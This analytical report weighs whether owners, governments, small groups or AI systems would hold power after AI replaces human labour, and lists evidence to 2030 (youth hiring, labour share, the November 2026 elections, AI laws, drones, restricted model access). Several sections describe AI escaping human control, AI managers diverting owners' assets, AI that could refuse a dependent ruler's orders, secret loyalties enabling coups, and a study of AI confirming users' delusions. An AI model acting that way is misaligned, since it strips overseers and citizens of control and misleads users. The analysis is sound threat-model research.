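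## Who holds the leverage afterwards: owners, governments or AI systems

Once AI can replace even researchers and soldiers, people in power no longer need ordinary citizens' cooperation. Some person, group or AI system will still decide what the economy makes and whom the law protects. Kaczynski, whom Joy quoted in 2000, suggested that this would be a tiny elite or the machines themselves. Recent writers add owners and governments as possibilities.

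| Who ends up in charge | Why | What they would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI companies, data centres and robots | AI does the work, so nearly all income goes to them | Courts and police that protect property, and AI managers that act for them |
| Governments | They command armies and can tax or seize companies | The companies that build and run the AI |
| One leader or a small group | Machines replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse orders | AI that keeps obeying |
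| AI systems | They run firms and public offices that people no longer understand | Electricity, chips and factories, which machines might eventually maintain |

Owners, governments and small groups would all depend on somebody or something else, so power might not stay with any of them.

### Why owners might stay in charge

Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that owners will hold the leverage. By capital he means factories and data centres as well as money. Laine, who later co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, thinks people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces human work will keep their advantage permanently, because nobody will be able to overtake them by working harder or having a better idea. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises how this could freeze society. If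 AI gives everyone about equally good investment advice, everyone earns the same return, and a family with a thousand times its neighbour's wealth stays a thousand times richer however fast the economy grows.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect wealth inequality to grow. The rich save more of their income and can invest in private companies that small savers can't. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. In the past, having more machines also raised wages, which limited inequality, but that stops once robots can operate the machines. Unless governments tax capital heavily, they expect nearly everything to end up belonging to whoever was richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs.

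Most people own very little of what AI would make valuable. The richest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others have most of their wealth in a house, which isn't useful for running robots or data centres.

A small shareholding could still keep a family comfortable. If AI made all shares a hundred times more valuable, $10,000 in shares would become $1 million. But the family would own the same tiny fraction of the market, so it would have no more say than before.

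People with no shares would depend on the state or on charity. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold for the gift to provide $500,000 for each person on Earth. He has complained that readers took his essay as advice about saving. His main point was that powerful people would have less reason to care about everyone else, which is a problem for anyone living on a basic income.

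### Why owners might lose control

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge compares humanity with the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they should have been able to buy the factories and railways, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players.

Millidge thinks the landowners lost out partly because the new wealth came from new kinds of business that they didn't understand. Some of the gains always went to newcomers. The landowners couldn't buy a share of everything, since most of the growth was in new firms, and even today no fund owns a piece of every start-up. They also couldn't charge a factory owner the most he would pay for a site, because only he knew how much it was worth to him.

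He argues that even a small leak of this kind eventually dilutes the original owners. Suppose they start with all the capital, the economy doubles every year, everyone reinvests everything, and newcomers take a fraction *l* of what the owners' capital earns. The owners' share of the economy is then multiplied by (1 − *l*/2) each year.

| Part of the owners' gains that newcomers take | Owners' share after ten doublings | Owners' wealth compared with the start |
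|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

If incumbents failed to capture only 1 percent of the value of new growth, their share of the economy would barely shrink over ten doublings, so the argument depends on a much larger loss. Millidge thinks they probably capture less than half of that value today. If they captured half, after ten doublings they would be 58 times richer but hold only about 6 percent of the economy, so he expects people to live much better and still lose control.

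The comparison with aristocrats is imperfect because the industrialists who displaced them were also people. Humanity as a whole loses wealth only if the newcomers are AI systems that can own things. Kulveit's group and Drago and Laine want laws against such ownership. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose companies that AI runs but identifiable people must own. They admit, however, that the owner of a successful company might let its AI managers use some of the assets for their own goals, as a sort of salary. Wealth could therefore start passing to AI systems legally and with the owner's consent.

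The aristocrats' decline was also slow. According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, more than half of Britain's very rich men were still landowners around 1880, and the House of Lords could block laws until 1911. But economic growth was slow too. An economy growing at 2 percent a year takes about 350 years to double ten times, compared with about ten years at the pace in AI 2040.

Millidge's best argument is that people could still own everything on paper long after they had stopped being able to direct it. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more and care more about each decision. AI managers would be faster and better informed than any human manager, and would work in industries that their owners barely understood. Owners could lose control even to AI managers that weren't hostile, if nobody could check the AI's work well enough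 to overrule it.

### What companies and governments can force each other to do

Millidge assumes peace and normal business conditions. Owners also need courts that recognise their property and police who enforce the rulings. A commenter on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* thought the important question was whether that enforcement would change radically. Another pointed out that money has value only if others accept it. A nuclear power plant that supplies AI would stay valuable, but its shareholders benefit only if the company can keep it.

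In principle, governments have more leverage than companies. They can arrest a company's executives, cut off its electricity or take it over. The East India Company, whose army was about twice the size of Britain's around 1800, still needed a charter from Parliament, and in 1858 Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown. American presidents have less freedom to take over companies. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them within two months because no law allowed the seizure.

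In 2026 the American government has mostly sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. September's accord between President Trump and six of them calls for oversight by company boards, among other measures (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It sets no single testing method and no common government-appointed auditor, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). At a later meeting with officials, they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

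This was a step back for the government. In June, Trump had ordered a scheme, also voluntary, under which officials would examine the most advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he called the new approach corporate "self-policing".

The administration has been firmer when AI has interfered with its own systems. Between May and August, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, says the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected fix their systems. He said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026).

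Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October and which is considering compulsory incident reports. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean any AI. The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Unions are not on that list, although many of the scenarios expect AI to destroy workers' leverage.

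State governments have passed binding laws on AI. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. Such fines are small for these companies, and taxes threaten their owners much more. Fortune reports that by early October Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had spent $102 million opposing a proposed California tax on billionaires that could cost him $13 billion. That is less than 1 percent of his potential loss, so the spending would make sense even if it only slightly reduced the chance of the tax passing.

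It is hard to tell from this record whether the government or the companies are stronger. The White House may have asked for so little because the companies are powerful, or because it also wants fast AI development. It has been willing to punish a single company, as when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. But when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, it announced the pause as its own decision. So far the government has found it easier to act against one company than to set the pace for all of them.

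Taxing the owners could become harder as AI spreads. Trammell and Patel point out that a factory that needs no workers can go almost anywhere, including international waters or space. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. He leaves his existing factories where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. That country will hold twice as much of his capital as the first after most of a decade if the return is 5 percent, but in less than a year if it is 100 percent.

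Governments could respond to this by cooperating. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on their American payments if they hid American customers, and Switzerland, whose economy was far too small to resist, gave up much of its banking secrecy. But Trammell and Patel warn that a country that attracted most of the world's robot factories might soon outgrow all the others and have no reason to fear sanctions.

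Power between firms and governments depends on which could manage longer without the other. Today the government can switch between several AI suppliers, and each of them needs chips, electricity and a jurisdiction to operate in. A company would have the advantage if its AI ran both the tax office and the air force. According to Crowell & Moring, the administration has already ordered a new version of America.gov in which people reach federal services through an AI chatbot. The chatbot is a minor use and easy to undo, but a government that made many such choices with one supplier would gradually lose the ability to refuse that supplier anything.

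### How rule by a few could lead to rule by AI

In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, bought large numbers of enslaved soldiers, called mamluks, because he didn't trust his other troops. The mamluks had no local families or allies, so they should have been loyal only to him. He died in 1249. The next year they killed his son and took power, and their successors ruled Egypt until 1517.

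A leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI would be taking a similar risk. Removing the people who might refuse his orders also removes the people who could run the country without AI. He then learns what is happening mostly from AI, including whether it is obeying him. If he spends ten hours a day checking decisions, at five minutes each, he can check 120, which is about one in 8,000 if his AI makes a million a day. Switching it off would end his rule, since nobody else is left to enforce it. The AI then has the leverage that soldiers used to have, because it could refuse his orders and he could not rule without it.

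The same applies to a group, such as the Oversight Committee in AI 2027, and to wealthy owners. One commenter on Laine's essay suspected that if people relied on superintelligent advisers to get what they wanted, the advisers would really be in control. The steps can also happen quickly, because a leader who insists on checking everything would fall behind rivals who don't.

A leader's dependence on AI gives the AI leverage only if it has goals of its own and would withhold its work to pursue them. A pacemaker, for example, has no power over the patient who would die without it. If AI's makers succeed in building systems that obey, the ruling group stays in charge, perhaps more securely than any past government, because nobody under it can mutiny. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI agents with independent goals, because customers want agents that do what they ask. He expects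 agents with independent goals to come from mistakes, malicious people or a gradual increase in autonomy, and thinks some will eventually escape human control.

A leader could protect himself by keeping an alternative to the force he depends on. The Ottoman sultans also relied on an army of enslaved soldiers, the janissaries, who killed one sultan in 1622. Two centuries later Mahmud II trained other troops and used them to destroy the janissaries, and his dynasty lasted until 1922. A modern ruler could keep a rival company's AI in reserve, but it might have the same faults as the first if the two companies trained them in similar ways. Keeping people who could take over the AI's work would be safer, but they could also refuse his orders, so he would be giving back some of the leverage he had taken away.

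Even if AI systems obeyed perfectly, no living person might end up in control. Trammell and Patel think it may be much easier to bind AI to a fixed policy than to bind people, and they expect wealthy families to use better legal and technical means to stop heirs from spending the family fortune. A dictator could bind a country in a similar way. After his death, the AI would keep enforcing his instructions, and nobody would have the authority to change them.

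### Whether voters could still overrule them

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, expect people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters could ban AI from critical industries, limit the size of an AI-run company based on its record, or require different training methods so that AI systems don't all share the same goals. The AI-run companies they propose would also give the state leverage over AI. Whatever an AI system is trying to do, it needs computing power, which costs money, and a court could confiscate a company's money if its AI broke the law. The state could also tax these companies and pay the proceeds to people who had lost their jobs.

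This works as long as the officials who confiscate the money answer to voters. Arbel and colleagues assume they do, but the coup scenarios question it. Even so, Millidge also expects people's political power to outlast their economic power. Since welfare states have been growing, he thinks a good deal of the new wealth will probably reach people who no longer work. He thinks the whole process could take many decades or even centuries, which would give voters far more elections in which to act than the AI Futures Project's scenarios do.

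Trammell and Patel argue that while democracy lasts, redistribution should get easier. Governments let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage them to work hard, and that reason disappears when machines do the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

Trammell and Patel explain why democracy might last by distinguishing being necessary for production from being able to destroy. AI may make ordinary people unnecessary for production while making them more able to cause destruction, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They don't want anyone to release one, but they suggest that a society could deliberately arrange for its citizens to hold enough "real power" to demand a say, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym.

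In a reply under the essay, a commenter writing as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that people could hold leverage by threatening to use bioweapons. The commenter argues that bioweapons kill people but do little harm to a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, a large and free population would be a danger to the state, giving it a reason to want fewer people or to control them more closely. The commenter accepts that violence might still give people some influence in the short term, but expects predictive policing to detect dissent before dissenters can organise.

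## Observations that would tell the accounts apart

How long voters could overrule owners, leaders or AI systems depends on which kind of leverage they lose first, and some evidence about that should arrive before 2030. An observation helps to choose between two accounts only if it is more likely under one than under the other. For example, if a reader thinks two accounts are equally likely, an event with a 60 percent chance under the first and a 20 percent chance under the second should raise the reader's confidence in the first from 50 to 75 percent. An event with a 90 percent chance under both should not change that confidence.

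Much of the news about AI is therefore less useful for telling the accounts apart than it seems. Better test scores, bigger data centres, higher revenue at AI companies and public dislike of AI fit every account, including Narayanan and Kapoor's. So does an ordinary presidential election in 2028, which even AI 2027 and the story of the secret coup include. A long stall in AI progress would be more informative, because it would count heavily against AI 2027.

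The accounts differ more clearly on eight other points. They rarely include forecasts for these exact measures, so most of the entries are inferences from their arguments.

| By about 2030 | Gradual disempowerment, intelligence curse | AI-enabled coups, AI 2027 | AI 2040 | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Employers hire ever fewer | Some lose out early | Many manage AI agents | The decline levels off |
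| Senior staff | They lose jobs next | Most still have jobs when control is lost | They keep jobs into the 2030s | They keep their jobs |
| Labour share | Falls quickly | Changes late | Falls in the 2030s | Drifts slowly |
| Revenue from wages | Falls quickly | Changes late | Permit sales replace it in the 2030s | Stays high |
| AI laws that voters want | Companies weaken them | Rivalry with China or an emergency overrides them | Congress passes them, and a treaty follows | Legislatures pass them slowly |
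| Armed force | Governments automate it to save money and keep up with rivals | Machines obey one leader or a small group | Treaty inspections limit secret projects | People stay in command |
| The strongest AI | Companies sell it widely | A few insiders keep it | Companies publish their methods | Many people can use it |
| AI's advice | People rarely overrule it | Leaders can't check it | Outsiders can test it | People supervise it |

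### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the hiring freeze that Drago and Laine predict. It uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month, and divides occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI language models could help with or do.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. Employers are hiring fewer young people in the exposed jobs but are not losing or dismissing more of them, which fits a hiring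 freeze.

Google economists blamed interest rates for young workers' weaker employment in occupations exposed to AI, according to Fortune (2026). Rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points behind that in the least exposed. The gap was 17.8 points after they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Allowing for remote work narrowed it to about 15 points.

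Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference, halving the estimate to about 9 points, because many exposed jobs employ mostly graduates. Graduates may have fared worse because the pandemic damaged their education, or because AI is best at the kind of knowledge universities teach. In the second case, the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

The payroll sample may also exaggerate the decline. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. But the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain since 2022. Employers are probably hiring fewer young people in exposed jobs, but the true gap may be well below 19 percent, and AI may explain only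 part of it.

The employment gap for young workers fits both the intelligence curse and AI 2027, in which junior programmers also struggle to find work by late 2026, but it could help to separate both from Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. If the gap kept growing by about 4 points a year, it would reach about 35 percent by mid-2030. Faster growth that also showed up in national surveys would favour the intelligence curse. If the gap stopped growing because young people had moved into new kinds of work, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* describes the Stanford group's plan for monthly updates, which would show the direction before 2030.

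### Whether losses move up to senior staff

The pyramid replacement that Drago and Laine describe should eventually reach experienced workers. The Stanford figures show how far it might have gone by June 2026. They give the difference, in percentage points, between employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations and growth in the least exposed, for two sets of firms.

| Age | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
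|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −18 | −19 |
| 26–30 | −5 | −7 |
| 31–34 | −1 | −3 |
| 35–40 | 0 | −3 |
| 41–49 | +3 | +2 |
| 50 and over | −1 | −2 |

Apart from the youngest group's, the only difference clearly larger than chance is the 7-point one for 26–30-year-olds. The freeze might be moving up a layer, but the choice of firms affects this difference.

Age is also a poor stand-in for rank. Someone who was 24 in 2022 will be 32 in 2030, so by then the people companies never hired will be missing from the older groups, even if no company freezes hiring above the bottom layer. Dismissals would be better evidence. So far, workers of all ages have been leaving or losing their jobs less often than in 2022, in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

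The next recession will be a good test of Drago and Laine's account, because they expect layoffs to start then. Every recession brings layoffs, but if companies dismissed experienced staff in occupations exposed to AI more than other workers and did not rehire them in the recovery, pyramid replacement would be much more plausible. If companies did rehire them, the process would have stalled near the bottom of the pyramid.

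### Labour share and adoption

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the labour share in American businesses outside farming fell from about 64 percent around 2000 to about 54 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Most of that fall came before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused it. The data-centre boom can also lower the labour share without replacing anybody. Companies count the wear on their chips as part of output, and chips lose value within a few years, so a country that buys more of them will show a lower labour share. At the pace of the past 25 years, the American labour share would be about 52 percent in 2030. Drago and Laine's scenario requires a much steeper fall, and a figure well below 50 percent would be hard to explain as a continuation of the old trend. A fall that came only after a small group had taken control of the strongest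 AI would fit AI 2027 better.

The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, and at that pace it would be a little under half by mid-2030. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent. This fits Narayanan's view that companies buy the technology long before they reorganise around it. Kulveit's group and Drago and Laine would have a stronger case if the firms that used AI most cut staff while their profits jumped.

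### The share of public revenue from wages

The intelligence curse requires a government that no longer depends on taxing wages, and so far governments still do. In the 2025 fiscal year, payroll taxes brought in about a third of American federal revenue, personal income tax about half, and corporate income tax less than a tenth. If roughly two-thirds of personal income tax falls on pay, taxes on wages supplied about two-thirds of federal revenue.

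This figure will respond slowly. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which the government taxes as wages, so the boom may raise the wage share at first. Since 2025 American companies have also been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which postpones tax on AI profits. A drop in the wage share to half of revenue by 2030 would be large, but it would show only that the curse's precondition had been met.

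If a government cut schools it could easily afford while its income from AI rose, that would be strong evidence for the curse Drago and Laine describe. Ireland is a mild early case of a state with money from elsewhere. Corporate tax supplies more than a quarter of its tax revenue, and ten companies, mostly American, pay over half of that. Irish governments have used the money to increase public spending and build up savings funds. This is evidence that good institutions can help prevent the curse, but only weak evidence, because Ireland still gets most of its revenue from the people who live there.

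### What the November 2026 elections showed

On 3 November 2026, Americans had their first real chance to vote on AI. Voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local contests over data centres (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. About three-quarters of voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard backed a ban (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

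It is less clear how much AI affected the congressional elections. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1 percent said AI drove their vote (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The polls probably measured different things, since a voter can care about data centres and still vote mainly on prices. The voters Buchanan polled also listed AI companies among the industries that Democrats should crack down on.

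Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Two groups funded by the technology industry and its allies had spent heavily on opposite sides. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of the 17 candidates backed by Public First, which wants stricter AI rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, won their races. Of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

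This was a bad result for the industry, but Democrats did well nearly everywhere, so some of the industry's Republican candidates would probably have lost anyway. The industry also had one notable success in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a congressional primary. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him, and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. The win also hurt Leading the Future. After protests from OpenAI's employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group. In Florida, the group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for the winning candidate for governor, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

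### Whether voters' wishes become law

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December. The new Congress takes over in January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. They would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto.

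State legislatures have done more, though often through weaker laws than they first passed. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Colorado replaced its 2024 law in May 2026 with one that mostly requires companies to notify people, and the privacy group EPIC says the new version drops important safety and testing rules (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). But some laws have survived opposition. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group asked him to veto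 it.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed changing it to let stronger state laws stand.

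Kulveit and colleagues would expect companies to weaken laws in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor could call it the usual compromise of lawmaking. Federal inaction by itself is weak evidence for either view, because Congress has also failed to pass a general privacy law despite decades of public support. The best test is what happens after a law passes. If a regulator forced a leading company to delay or change a model by 2030, voters would still have leverage over the companies. If courts struck down state laws and Congress did not replace them, or if an emergency order suspended them, the accounts in which voters lose control would look more likely.

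Local votes are easier to turn into results, but they may have little bearing on AI. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data-centre costs (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Congress could solve that problem completely and still leave companies free to automate jobs or hide their best models.

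### Machines that need fewer willing people

The danger of a coup depends less on how many armed drones a country owns than on how many people must agree to use them. A ruler who wants to send 10,000 drones against his own citizens needs 10,000 willing pilots if every drone needs its own pilot, but only 100 if one person can direct a hundred drones.

Russia and Ukraine use drones in huge numbers, mostly with human pilots, though some can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only remotely controlled drones and ground robots. Pentagon rules require autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite those rules without asking Congress.

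Police forces have barely started using robots to kill. In 2016 officers in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. In late 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots, also controlled by people, to kill in emergencies, but reversed the decision about a week later after protests. The reversal shows that residents could still stop such a plan.

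Automated weapons used in a foreign war are weak evidence about a coup, because every account allows for armies that automate under pressure from an enemy. A secret loyalty would not show until someone used it. A government that bought machines able to use force at home without an officer's approval would be following the path to a coup that Forethought describes. A law forbidding such machines would make a military coup less likely if the armed forces obeyed it.

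### Who can use the strongest AI

Access to AI hacking capabilities has begun to resemble the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

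OpenAI's restriction has a good safety reason, so it doesn't show that anyone wants power. It also differs from the secrecy in AI 2027, because OpenAI told the public what it was holding back and released the rest of the model.

Forethought would be less worried if the testers given access included outside auditors and legislators from both parties. AI 2027 and the coup scenarios would gain support if, by 2030, several companies were using models internally for more than a year before release, up from months, and outsiders learned little in the meantime. Companies can conceal the length of this delay, though California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Good open models would be evidence against these scenarios if they stayed close behind the companies' best models.

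### How far people rely on AI's judgement

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to let AI decide more and more for them. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, is the largest study of this so far. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work for Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

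The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, hand their moral judgements to AI, or let AI make decisions that ought to reflect their own values. To protect privacy, one Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check, the stronger model's ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time.

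Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, such as the AI confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent, and signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. These last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never tell it. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

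When users rated conversations, they also gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm, which supports Kulveit's expectation that people will welcome AI's influence. Such conversations became more common among those sent in with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

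The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation alone, so it can't follow a person over time. It is also about individuals, whereas Kulveit worries mainly about companies and governments. Someone who asks Claude what to text a girlfriend gives up some judgement, but that doesn't weaken human control of a tax office. If the rates doubled by 2030, that would be bad for those users but wouldn't show that institutions had escaped human control.

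A better measure would be how often officials overrule the AI that advises them. A welfare office could record how many of the AI's recommendations its staff rejected, and independent reviewers could check a random sample of the recommendations for errors. If staff rejected fewer each year while the reviewers kept finding as many errors, people would be losing control in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear. If the errors fell too, staff would have good reason to trust the AI more.
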